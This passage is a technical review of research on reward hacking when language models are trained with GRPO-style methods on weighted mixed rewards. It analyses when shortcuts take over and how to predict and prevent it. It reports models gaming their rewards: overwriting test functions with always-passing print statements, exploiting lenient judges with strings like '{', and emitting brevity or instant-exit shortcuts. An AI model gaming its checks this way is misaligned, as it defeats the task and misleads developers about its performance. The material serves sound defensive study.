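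The proof pairs a shortcut with an honest attempt. Both earn the double reward with probability η, so we can let them earn it in the same cases. In the remaining cases, the shortcut always earns 0.5, while the honest attempt earns 0.5 with probability ρ and otherwise nothing. The shortcut therefore never earns less than the honest attempt, and sometimes earns more. Raising one response's reward while the rest of the group stays fixed can't lower its standardized advantage, so the shortcut's average advantage is higher than the honest attempt's, whatever the current policy.

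On-policy sampling, which means training on responses the current model has just produced, then compounds the lead. The average update to an action's score is proportional to its advantage multiplied by its probability, so an action with a positive advantage is reinforced more often as it becomes more common. This is also why a run can look healthy at the start. Suppose that ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, and the model fails outright 80 percent of the time, makes an honest attempt 19 percent of the time and takes the shortcut 1 percent of the time. Honest attempts at first become more common relative to the shortcut, because the model samples them 19 times as often and both do much better than failing. The shortcut's higher advantage determines the outcome only after outright failures have become rare.

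The theorem describes averaged dynamics in a very small model. Each step applies the expected update instead of one computed from sampled responses, and the analysis leaves out the KL penalty and the clipping that limits each update in practice. It also holds ρ fixed, whereas a language model improves at the task and shares its parameters among many prompts. The theorem doesn't guarantee a takeover within any practical time. With ρ = 0.5, η = 0.8 and the starting policy above, the recursion takes a million steps of size 0.1 before the shortcut reaches 99 percent. But the theorem does show that, with equal weights, an honest start doesn't prevent the shortcut from eventually taking over, except at ρ = 1 or η = 1, where whichever of the two actions starts ahead takes over.

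### Unequal weights

There is no comparable theorem for GRPO with a smaller weight on the secondary reward. Li and colleagues computed the average update exactly, for groups of eight and incompatible rewards, and looked for the largest weight at which honest attempts still prevail. They did this for two starting policies. One makes an honest attempt 85 percent of the time and takes the shortcut 5 percent. The other makes an honest attempt 10 percent of the time and takes the shortcut 60 percent. The table gives these largest weights as the ratio w/(1 − w), with w in brackets.

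| Success rate ρ | Exact gradient and Dr.GRPO | GRPO, mostly honest start | GRPO, mostly shortcut start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 (0.47) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.50) |
| 0.7 | 0.7 (0.41) | 0.88 (0.47) | 0.88 (0.47) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (0.33) | 0.52 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.22) |
| 0.3 | 0.3 (0.23) | 0.21 (0.17) | 0 |

An entry of 1 means every weight below 0.5 was safe. The zero means the shortcut took over at every ratio tested, down to 0.001.

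On easy prompts, GRPO is safer than the expected-reward calculation suggests. For ρ of 0.75 and above, honest attempts prevail whenever the secondary reward has even slightly less weight than the primary one. This is again because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of seven correct answers and one shortcut, the shortcut has the lowest reward, so its advantage is −2.65 however small the gap between its reward and the others'. At ρ = 0.9 and a ratio of 0.95, a shortcut's average reward is slightly higher than an honest attempt's, but by the same kind of calculation as before, a lone shortcut has an average advantage of −1.10. This protection vanishes at exactly equal weights, where the correct answers and the shortcut have the same reward. A designer with only easy prompts could therefore gain a lot by moving from w = 0.5 to w = 0.45.

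On hard prompts, the same division favors the shortcut. The shortcut took over at every ratio tested once ρ was 0.2 or lower if the starting policy made mostly honest attempts, and already at ρ = 0.45 if it mostly used the shortcut. The starting policy hardly mattered for ρ between 0.55 and 0.7, but it mattered a great deal at ρ = 0.5, where a weight of 0.3 is safe for a model that starts with mostly honest attempts and unsafe for one that starts with mostly shortcuts. Removing a shortcut that is already common may therefore require a much lower weight than preventing it.

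Li and colleagues also computed limits for partly compatible rewards. With η = 0.1 and a start of 50 percent failures, 5 percent shortcuts and 45 percent honest attempts, the primary reward needs to weigh about 1.1 times as much as the secondary one at ρ = 0.9, twice as much at ρ = 0.5 and 3.9 times as much at ρ = 0.3. These ratios are close to the 1/ρ that the exact gradient requires. GRPO can also end on a mixture of actions, which the exact gradient almost never does. At ρ = 0.7 and a ratio of 0.9, it settled on 74 percent shortcuts and 26 percent honest attempts, so an intermediate shortcut rate late in training does not prove that the takeover is still under way.

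If training follows the exact gradient, a weight just under 0.02 is safe on every prompt in the earlier mixed example set. Under GRPO, the shortcut eventually takes over on the 40 percent of prompts with ρ of 0.1 or less, at every weight Li and colleagues tested. They conclude that no single weight is safe for a set containing hard prompts.

This conclusion comes from numerical results on separate prompts, so it may be weaker evidence about language models than it seems. If a model can't tell hard prompts from easy ones, GRPO's strong penalties for shortcuts on the easy prompts might outweigh its push toward shortcuts on the hard ones. The model may also get better at solving hard prompts before the shortcut spreads. Still, lowering w has little effect on groups without correct answers, so a designer who wants a small weight to have a small effect should either use Dr.GRPO or remove prompts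 that the model almost never solves.

### Variance as a hidden weight

So far both signals have been either 0 or 1. Many secondary rewards are continuous scores, such as a readability index, and their scale then matters as much as their weight. Ichihara and colleagues analyse the sum of several rewards under GRPO. For a reward Rᵢ with standard deviation σᵢ, and a total with standard deviation σ, they show that in very large groups the correlation between Rᵢ and the advantage is

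(σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σσᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the sum of the covariances of Rᵢ with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the correlation is simply σᵢ/σ. Two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. The updates then depend almost entirely on the more variable reward, although the designer has given both the same weight. Dr.GRPO has the same problem, since omitting a division that applies to the whole sum leaves the proportions within it unchanged.

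The influence of the two terms depends on (1 − w)σ_P and wσ_A. For a signal that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5. If 5 percent of responses to a prompt are correct and 50 percent are short, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.22 and brevity 0.50. A weight of w = 0.3 then gives the two signals about equal influence on the advantages. The hidden weight also changes during training. It grows as a rare shortcut spreads to half the responses and shrinks again once nearly every response is short, which is too late to keep the model from learning the shortcut.

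Ichihara and colleagues first tested this on a bandit, a problem in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of 50 options and receives a random reward. Each option had a fixed true value. One reward reported that value with noise of standard deviation 10, another with noise of 0.1, and a third with noise of 1 and a negative dependence on the noisiest reward. With groups of eight, GRPO and Dr.GRPO learned the less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while a version that standardizes each reward separately improved all three. This is good evidence that a noisy reward can slow or prevent learning from a precise one, but weaker evidence about exploitation, because the same option was best on average for all three rewards and the policy never had to trade one off against another.

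Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into Japanese with two conflicting rewards. BLEURT is a learned score of translation quality, and jReadability is a formula for how easy Japanese text is to read. On the test data, the readability scores had a standard deviation two to four times that of the quality scores. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to compare each trained model's translations with the starting model's. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

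| Training method | BLEURT | jReadability | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr.GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability formula gives high scores to text with no difficult Japanese words, so the GRPO model learned to stop writing Japanese. In one example, its output was a simple English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for quality. In translation into Chinese, the share of outputs in another language similarly rose from 14.7 percent for the starting model to 68.7 percent under GRPO and 70.7 percent under Dr.GRPO, but it fell to 5.6 percent under MO-GRPO.

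When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese output dropped to 1.2 percent. Its translations were preferred to those of the starting model 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for MO-GRPO, so repairing the flawed reward removed most of the difference between the two methods. The researchers also estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and used those values throughout training. This prevented the exploitation about as well as recalculating them for every group. A designer can therefore fix a mismatch of scale by measuring the standard deviations before training and choosing the weights accordingly, although fixed values may fit badly if the text or the policy changes a lot.

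### Standardizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO, the method of Ichihara and colleagues, standardizes each reward within the group and then adds the results. Multiplying a reward by any positive constant doesn't change the advantages, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. This removes both accidental and deliberate differences of scale. If a designer passes (1 − w)P and wA to MO-GRPO as its two rewards, w has no effect on the advantages in any group, including those with correct answers. In the group with one correct answer, three shortcuts and four failures, the correct answer gets +1.87, each shortcut +0.91 and each failure −1.15, whatever the value of w.

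The weight has to be applied after the standardization. Ichihara and colleagues suggest this as future work and note that equal coefficients can be a problem when the objectives differ in priority. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a method from NVIDIA, does this. It standardizes each reward within its group, multiplies the results by the designer's weights and adds them. It then standardizes the sums over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing as the number of rewards increases.

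Applied in this way, the weight still affects the advantages in a group without correct answers. Correctness doesn't vary there, so it contributes nothing, while each of the three shortcuts gets 0.1 × 1.29, or +0.13, before the batch step. The batch step multiplies the advantages on all prompts by the same factor, so the shortcut's advantage remains small compared with those of correct answers on other prompts. For groups of eight and incompatible rewards, one can calculate that a rare shortcut begins to spread through a model that otherwise makes honest attempts when w/(1 − w) exceeds about 0.09 at ρ = 0.1, 0.35 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.79 at ρ = 0.9. These limits are somewhat below ρ, so they are stricter than the expected-reward threshold, but they don't fall to zero on hard prompts as GRPO's do. The calculation does not cover a model in which shortcuts are already common.

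Liu and colleagues had a different motive. They wanted to keep information that GRPO loses. With two responses and two binary rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes the advantages slightly smaller than in the examples above.) GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 for totals of 0 and 2, so earning both rewards counts for more than earning one.

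In one example from Liu and colleagues, three responses each have a total reward of 1, two because they earned one reward and the third because it earned the other. Each reward's own advantages are non-zero under GDPO, but with equal weights they cancel exactly in the sum, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. A step in the proofs of Li and colleagues also implies this cancellation. This case matters most for exploitation because it compares correct answers with shortcuts. GDPO can distinguish them in such a group only if the designer weights the two rewards differently.

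Liu and colleagues found that GDPO usually did better than GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools with one reward for correct calls, which ranged from −3 to 3, and another for the required format, which was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GDPO reached 32.8 percent accuracy and used the right format in 80.7 percent of responses, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 percent for GRPO. Dr.GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, reached 29.3 percent accuracy but never produced the right format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A possible cause is that the format reward has a much smaller range, and without the division it stays weak even in groups where only the format varies. In those groups, GRPO's division amplifies the format reward, just as it amplifies a shortcut. Dr.GRPO thus preserves the designer's weights, even when a weight is accidentally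 too small for the secondary reward to be learned.

Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics with equal weights for correctness and for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B began at 29.8 percent correct, with 91.5 percent of its responses over the limit. GRPO brought accuracy down to 23.1 percent and overlong responses to 10.8 percent, while GDPO kept accuracy at 29.4 percent with 6.5 percent over the limit. Under both algorithms, the length reward rose to its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped, and correctness recovered better under GDPO. They compare these models with the starting model, not with one trained on correctness alone, so the full effect of the length reward on accuracy is unknown.

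These runs provide little evidence about whether GDPO prevents a takeover, because a takeover would not have increased the total reward. After GRPO training, the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answered 94.1 percent of the problems in MATH, an easier set, and exceeded the limit only 0.5 percent of the time. A bare guess could have gained at most 0.005 of the length reward on average and would have lost most of the correctness reward. A generous token limit makes the two rewards highly compatible, unlike a 200-token limit on problems the model can barely solve.

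In that setting, Liu and colleagues held the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which corresponds to w of 0.50, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.20. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, the two intermediate values changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and only the lowest weight clearly increased it. Separate standardization gives the weight an effect in every group, but behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weight.

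Li and colleagues found that the success of MO-GRPO with equal weights depends on whether the rewards are compatible. Their theorem does not cover MO-GRPO, because a shortcut and a correct answer with the same total reward can receive different advantages. When the rewards are incompatible and shortcuts are rare, only the shortcut responses earn the secondary reward. That reward then has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it gives the shortcuts a large advantage. This amplification weakens if honest attempts also earn the secondary reward fairly often.

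With ρ = 0.9 and groups of eight, a model that almost always makes honest attempts will still drift to the shortcut if η is below about 0.18. This threshold rises to 0.30 at ρ = 0.85 and 0.49 at ρ = 0.8. For ρ of 0.75 or less, Li and colleagues found no safe value of η up to 0.6, the highest they report. MO-GRPO with equal weights therefore protects against the shortcut only where the model already solves most problems and often earns both rewards.

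Above the limit, the outcome depends on where training starts. At ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.2, a policy that started with 5 percent shortcuts and 45 percent honest attempts ended almost entirely on honest attempts. A policy that started with 20 percent shortcuts and 50 percent honest attempts ended on the shortcut, even though it began with more honest attempts than the first. The language models in the same paper mostly behaved like the policies that ended on the shortcut, and MO-GRPO collapsed much as GRPO did.

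## Estimating how soon a takeover will come

Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has taken it, so the time until a takeover depends on how often the starting model takes the shortcut. It also depends on how much the primary reward varies between responses, because when it hardly varies, differences in total reward come mostly from the second term. A designer can measure both before training.

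### Planted words

The earlier planted-word experiments come from *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a study on Prime Intellect's own blog that also offers readers free credits for the company's training service. Prime Intellect trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. Most prompts listed writing constraints, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and the word "energy" at least twice. The primary reward, P, was normally the average score on these checks. The secondary reward, A, was 1 if the response contained a planted word that the prompt did not mention. The two were combined as (1 − w)P + wA, as above. The post doesn't report w or the number of seeds, and it doesn't compare different weights, so it can't show how the weight affects timing.

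To study starting frequency, Prime Intellect dropped the constraints, asked for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. In the table, the third column is the starting frequency multiplied by 128. The last column shows how long each run would have taken if the time were inversely proportional to the starting frequency, scaled to match "midnight".

| Word | Starting frequency | Expected uses per step at the start | Steps to 50% use | One-over-frequency prediction |
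|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 | 180 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 | 90 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 | 60 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 | – |

Even "Tuesday", which has no obvious place in a forest story, had reached 47.7 percent by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows exploitation but that no level of rarity is safe. The runs support that conclusion only down to about one use in 640 responses. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 samples, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. The exact shape of the curve at the rare end is therefore unreliable, though the order of the words is believable.

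### Does the wait grow as one over the frequency?

The three-action model of Li and colleagues is tabular, so each action has its own adjustable score that nothing else influences. The update to a score is proportional to the action's probability, so if a rare shortcut has a roughly constant advantage, its probability p grows by about kp² per update, where k combines the step size and the advantage. Therefore 1/p falls by about k per update, and a shortcut that starts at probability p₀ needs roughly 1/(kp₀) updates to become common, or twice as many if p₀ is halved.

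Growth of this kind is slow for a long time and then very fast. A shortcut that starts at 1 percent has reached only 2 percent when half the time to takeover has passed, and 10 percent when nine tenths has passed.

In Prime Intellect's experiment, the time a word took to take over depended less on its frequency than this. "Tuesday" was 50 times rarer than "forgotten" but took only about nine times as long. Prime Intellect describes a curve that flattens below 1 percent, where each further halving of frequency should add little time. But "Tuesday" was half as frequent as "copper" and took more than 55 additional training steps.

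A network might beat the tabular prediction partly because its actions share parameters. Rewarding a story about a copper key also makes other stories about keys and metal more likely, and some of those will mention copper. Prime Intellect's counts of other words fit this account. In the "Tuesday" run, nine other tracked words shifted by more than 5 percentage points, including "iron" (up 20), "seven" (up 12) and "river" (up 10), while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model had moved from atmospheric fairy tales to more specific adventure stories, in which a weekday fits better. In the "copper" run, the other words barely shifted, since "copper" already suited a forest story.

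Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this more carefully in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by controlling the starting frequencies. Their reward came from a language model judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution. Such a string is equivalent to a shortcut response, although the reward is not a weighted sum.

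Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of 14 patterns of this kind, each making up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the data. They then trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps of 256 responses. They calculated each pattern's exposure in advance, which is the number of responses per step times the share that show the pattern times the chance that the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take hold, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often was first in only 6.

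The onset step was almost exactly inversely proportional to exposure, with a slope of −1.03 on logarithmic scales, so the tabular prediction held for a real network. The result probably differs from Prime Intellect's because a lone "{" has few related responses that could speed up its learning, but nobody has tested this explanation. In six later runs with only two planted patterns each, exploitation began at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, so the fit is only rough.

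When a program checks the secondary reward, every shortcut response earns it, so exposure is the expected number of shortcuts per step. The exposure needed for a takeover differs between setups. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, whereas "Tuesday" took hold in Prime Intellect's setup from a starting exposure of 0.2. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times as high, which may account for much of the gap.

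Lyu and colleagues also qualify the claim that no shortcut is too rare for a model to learn. Before the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 patterns, and three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A shortcut can be rare enough to go unexploited in a run of fixed length, though the model might still learn it in a longer run.

### Where frequency misleads

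A shortcut's starting frequency predicts little if the attempts don't earn the reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. Both models tried this from the first step, but they wrote tests that their own solutions failed. By about step 10 they had returned to solving the problems. After about step 25 they replaced the tests with print statements that always passed, and this version took over. The pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models. A designer who uses the frequency of attempts should therefore count only those that earn the reward.

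The shortcut that is most frequent at the start may also not be the one that lasts. Lyu and colleagues designed four runs in which the judge accepted the more frequent pattern less often than the other. In three of them, the more frequent pattern became established first and the other later replaced it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports a similar shift in programming tasks where the prompt showed the model some of the tests. Wrong programs that happened to pass the visible tests were common at the start, and programs with the expected outputs written into them were much rarer, but the programs with written-in outputs came to dominate.

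Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They found that a starting model that exploited more often could take longer to reach a 50 percent exploitation rate than one that exploited less often. Even for the same starting model, the time varied with the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of responses per prompt. More responses per prompt made the takeover happen sooner, as one would expect if the number of shortcuts sampled per step matters.

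*Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a case in which the takeover hardly happened. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems whose tests had 26 kinds of weakness. Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to exploit these weaknesses very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of exploitation rose a fifth as fast as the reward. The measure rose partly because weak tests passed faulty programs that were not written to exploit them.

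Qwen models do learn some shortcuts. The Qwen3-1.7B of Li and colleagues learned to give negative answers from a starting rate of 0.7 percent, and the Qwen3 models of Deng and colleagues learned to overwrite tests. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't carry a tendency to exploit from one problem to the next. In a separate experiment, it fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35 percent. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in under 5 percent. If each kind of exploit has to become common separately, the discoveries are split among 26 kinds, and a takeover takes longer. This delay doesn't apply to a brevity reward, since the same short guess earns it on every problem.

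### Tasks that offer little competition

Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the planted word, "silver", the same, and varied the task's difficulty by changing which constraints counted and how their scores were combined.

| Primary reward | Its course during training | Steps to 50% use of the word |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
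| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model could not solve the task, somewhat more slowly when it had already solved it, and most slowly when it could improve gradually. The speeds differed because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. If all eight responses in a group have the same primary score, whether 0 or 1, a single response containing "silver" gets the maximum advantage of +2.65 at any weight. If the primary scores vary independently of the word with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average advantage of a single response containing it is only about +0.5 at w = 0.1.

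Prime Intellect doesn't say whether its algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Without the division, the word's average advantage would be the same in both groups. The primary reward could then slow the word's spread only if it added noise to the updates or if including the word made the other constraints harder to meet.

The evidence for the ranking is weak. The two tasks that allowed gradual improvement differ by 19 steps, about as much as the task out of reach differs from the average of all checks. Repeated runs can differ by that much. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median onset of five more with identical settings, the error averaged 24 percent.

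Wu and Tang provide stronger evidence that scarce primary reward speeds up a takeover. They limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, which weakened the primary signal without changing the problems. As the limit fell from 50 to 10, the takeover came sooner in both models. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never returned to overwriting the tests, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did.

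A solved task gives good protection against shortcuts that replace the work, but almost none against an addition that leaves the primary score intact. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, in 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. Their judge gave a shortcut the same reward as a correct answer, so a model that usually solved the problem had little to gain from it. Prime Intellect's word, by contrast, earned a bonus on top of a completed task. With a brevity reward, the pressure to earn the bonus can go on to shorten the working until correctness suffers.

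Prime Intellect also tried to block the planted word, "silver", by adding a constraint that no word could contain the letter "v". The word spread more readily, which Prime Intellect attributes to the constraint being hard to meet with any vocabulary, so that the primary reward stopped improving sooner. The penalty was probably also small. If ten checks count equally, breaking one loses at most a tenth of the primary reward, and using "silver" still raises the total reward at any w above 0.09. If the model would have broken the constraint anyway with some other word, using "silver" adds no penalty.

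A warning in the prompt did no better. Instructing the models not to write about metals or metallic colours made the takeover come sooner, at step 41 instead of 64 for the 1B model and step 53 instead of 66 for a 3B model. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals in effect raises silver's starting frequency, but it doesn't report the frequency under each prompt. When the prompt gave permission to optimize for any scoring pattern, the 1B model reached the takeover at step 51, but the 3B model did not reach it within 100 steps.

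In every run where the word took over, the variance of the secondary reward within groups peaked within two steps of the moment when use of the word passed 50 percent for good. This is mostly because a reward that is either 0 or 1 varies most when half the responses earn it, though Prime Intellect presents the peak as the point of greatest pressure towards the word. The rise from almost no use to half of all responses took about 20 steps. Someone who waits for the variance to peak will notice the takeover only when it is half complete, and could see it earlier by tracking the rate of use.

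### An estimate before training

A designer can make a useful estimate by sampling the starting model. The samples should use the exact training prompts, system message and token limit, because changing any of these can change how often the shortcut occurs. For each difficulty level, Lyu and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 250 prompts. Those 4,000 responses were about 5 percent of the number generated in one of their training runs. For a mixed reward, the designer scores each response on both terms, then records how often responses earn the secondary reward while failing the task and how often the model succeeds on each prompt. If the worry is an addition like the planted word, the designer counts every response that earns the secondary reward, even if it succeeds at the task.

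Suppose that 10 of 4,000 responses are shortcuts, which is 0.25 percent, or an average of 0.64 per step in batches of 256. To estimate when the takeover will come, the designer needs at least one earlier run with similar settings. If a run that started at 1 percent reached the takeover at step 100, the one-over-frequency rule predicts step 400 for the new run. Takeover times for Prime Intellect's words were closer to one over the square root of the frequency, which gives step 200. The range is wide, but both estimates put a run of 1,000 steps at risk of a takeover.

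The prompts to flag are those where the shortcut rate is above zero and the success rate is near 0 or 1. When the success rate is near 0, a shortcut that earns the secondary reward faces little competition from correct responses. When it is near 1, the main danger is a secondary reward that a correct response can also earn. Eight samples per prompt are too few to identify these prompts reliably, since all eight attempts can fail on a problem that the model solves fairly often.

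The designer can use the same samples to estimate whether a shortcut is likely to spread at the planned weight. The designer puts one shortcut response into a group with seven responses sampled for the same prompt, computes the shortcut's GRPO advantage, and repeats this with many different groups. If the average is positive, the shortcut will probably spread on that prompt. Lyu and colleagues tested a related score, which combines a pattern's frequency with its expected advantage. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one in 99.3 percent of comparisons, compared with 97.4 percent for exposure. Nobody has yet tested such a score on weighted sums.

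If none of 4,000 responses is a shortcut, the true rate could still be as high as 0.075 percent, or one shortcut every five steps in batches of 256. "Tuesday" started at about the same rate. Asking the model outright to look for shortcuts, as EleutherAI did, can reveal ones it is able to find but that ordinary sampling misses, although this doesn't show how often the model will use them.

Deng and colleagues offer a more precise method for teams that train repeatedly on the same prompts. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the chance of a correct response, an exploit or something else on each prompt, and uses earlier runs to estimate how a reward for a response to one prompt changes behaviour on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the 0.6B model, they predicted the median onset for eight training setups of the 4B model with an error of 11.3 percent. They also used it to choose four prompt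 orders, which delayed the takeover by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary ones.

Putting easy prompts first led to an earlier takeover than many of the alternative orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard prompts come after the model has discovered the shortcut, and few correct responses compete with it on those prompts. A designer who trains in that order should repeat the sampling from a saved checkpoint before the hard prompts begin, because the shortcut rate and the success rates will have changed.

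## Experiments that vary the weight

A designer can predict what a mixture will do from the success rate and the shortcut's starting frequency. To test the prediction, the designer can run a weight sweep, which means training the same model several times, changing only w, and comparing the results. Few published sweeps involve a bonus that a model can earn without doing the task. The most informative one comes from the same experiments as the brevity runs.

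### Two models and four bonuses

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 500 steps in every run, with a batch size of 256 and no KL penalty. The problems came from the hard part of Big-Math, a large collection of math problems with known answers, and responses could have at most 512 tokens. The secondary reward went to responses under 200 tokens in one set of runs and to negative final answers in another. All runs of a given model shared the same starting point and data. The table gives pass@4 on held-out problems and, after the slash, the share of responses that earned the secondary reward at the end of training.

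| Training | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.140 / 2% | 0.140 / 1% | 0.076 / 1% | 0.076 / 1% |
| Correctness only | 0.481 / 11% | 0.481 / 4% | 0.634 / 20% | 0.634 / 4% |
| GRPO, w = 0.5 | 0.138 / 100% | 0.026 / 100% | 0.220 / 100% | 0.041 / 100% |
| GRPO, w = 0.1 | 0.202 / 100% | 0.040 / 100% | 0.213 / 100% | 0.616 / 4% |
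| Dr.GRPO, w = 0.5 | 0.174 / 100% | 0.036 / 100% | 0.212 / 100% | 0.039 / 100% |
| MO-GRPO, equal weights | 0.151 / 100% | 0.033 / 100% | 0.217 / 100% | 0.021 / 100% |

In 15 of the 16 cells with a second reward, at least 99 percent of the final responses earned it. The exception is the 4B model trained with the negative-answer bonus at w = 0.1. It scored almost as well as the model trained on correctness alone and gave negative answers about as often.

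Dr.GRPO did about as badly as GRPO, which is expected because equal weights are above the critical weight. Dr.GRPO should help at small weights, but Li and colleagues trained it only at equal weights, so their runs do not test that prediction.

The programming runs used 3,741 training problems and 185 held-out ones, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. With a reward for correctness alone, pass@4 was 0.325 on the 1.7B model and 0.593 on the 4B model. With an equal-weight bonus for programs that finish in under 60 milliseconds, it was 0.096 and 0.350. With the bonus for exiting within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program can earn, it was 0.000 and 0.108, and 98 and 91 percent of programs exited at once. Before training, 64 percent of the 1.7B model's programs and 30 percent of the 4B model's already did so, probably because many of them crashed. The instant-exit runs therefore show what happens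 to a common shortcut but provide little evidence about a rare one.

The speed bonus had some of its intended effect on the 4B model. The share of programs that were both correct and faster than the reference solution rose from 16.4 percent when only correctness was rewarded to 20.1 percent when correctness and speed had equal weights. On the 1.7B model, that share fell from 10.3 to 4.3 percent. Someone who needs only fast, correct programs might accept the 4B result, even though the model solved far fewer problems.

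### Weights from 0.1 to 0.5

Li and colleagues ran their full sweep on the 1.7B model with the negative-answer bonus, varying w from 0.1 to 0.5. Every run ended with nearly 100 percent negative answers and between 2 and 3 percent correct, compared with 31 percent correct under the correctness reward alone. Within this range, smaller weights delayed the collapse but did not change the final result.

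This result is stronger than it may seem, because at the two lowest weights the collapsed model earned less mixed reward than it could have. The next table shows the reward under each mixture for three policies: the starting model, the model trained on correctness alone, and a collapsed model that is right 2.5 percent of the time and always gives a negative answer.

| w | Starting model | Correctness-only model | Collapsed model |
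|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

The break-even weight between the last two policies is about 0.23. Above that weight, the collapsed model has the higher mixed reward, so the runs at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 ended at the higher-scoring policy. At w = 0.1, training raised the model's mixed reward from 0.06 to 0.12, where it stayed, although the same model could reach 0.28 in the same number of steps if trained without the bonus. The collapses at low weights were therefore caused by the path that training took, and a designer who compared only the average rewards of the two finished models would have judged w = 0.1 safe.

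There are two possible explanations. One is that the starting model solved only 6.8 percent of the problems, which puts the critical weight at about 0.04. All five weights in the sweep were therefore above it at the start, and the model may have learned the shortcut before it got better at the problems. The other is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight in groups without a correct answer. The sweep can't separate the two because it has no weight below 0.04, but a GRPO run at w = 0.02 could. The model should learn the task if the early critical weight is the full explanation, and still collapse if the division is the cause.

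On the 4B model, Li and colleagues tried only w = 0.1 and w = 0.5. At w = 0.1, pass@4 was 0.616 with the bonus for negative answers and 0.213 with the bonus for brevity. The brevity run is another case in which a model collapsed and earned less reward than it could have. It ended at 0.28 on its own mixture, while the correctness-only model scores 0.47 on that mixture.

The difference probably arises because the shortcuts had opposite effects on correctness at the start. The starting 4B model was right only 4.9 percent of the time, mostly because it ran out of tokens. Once it had learned to guess in a few tokens, it was right 20 percent of the time, so short guesses initially increased both rewards. A model that always answers with a negative number is right only about 3 percent of the time, so that shortcut reduced the correctness reward from the beginning.

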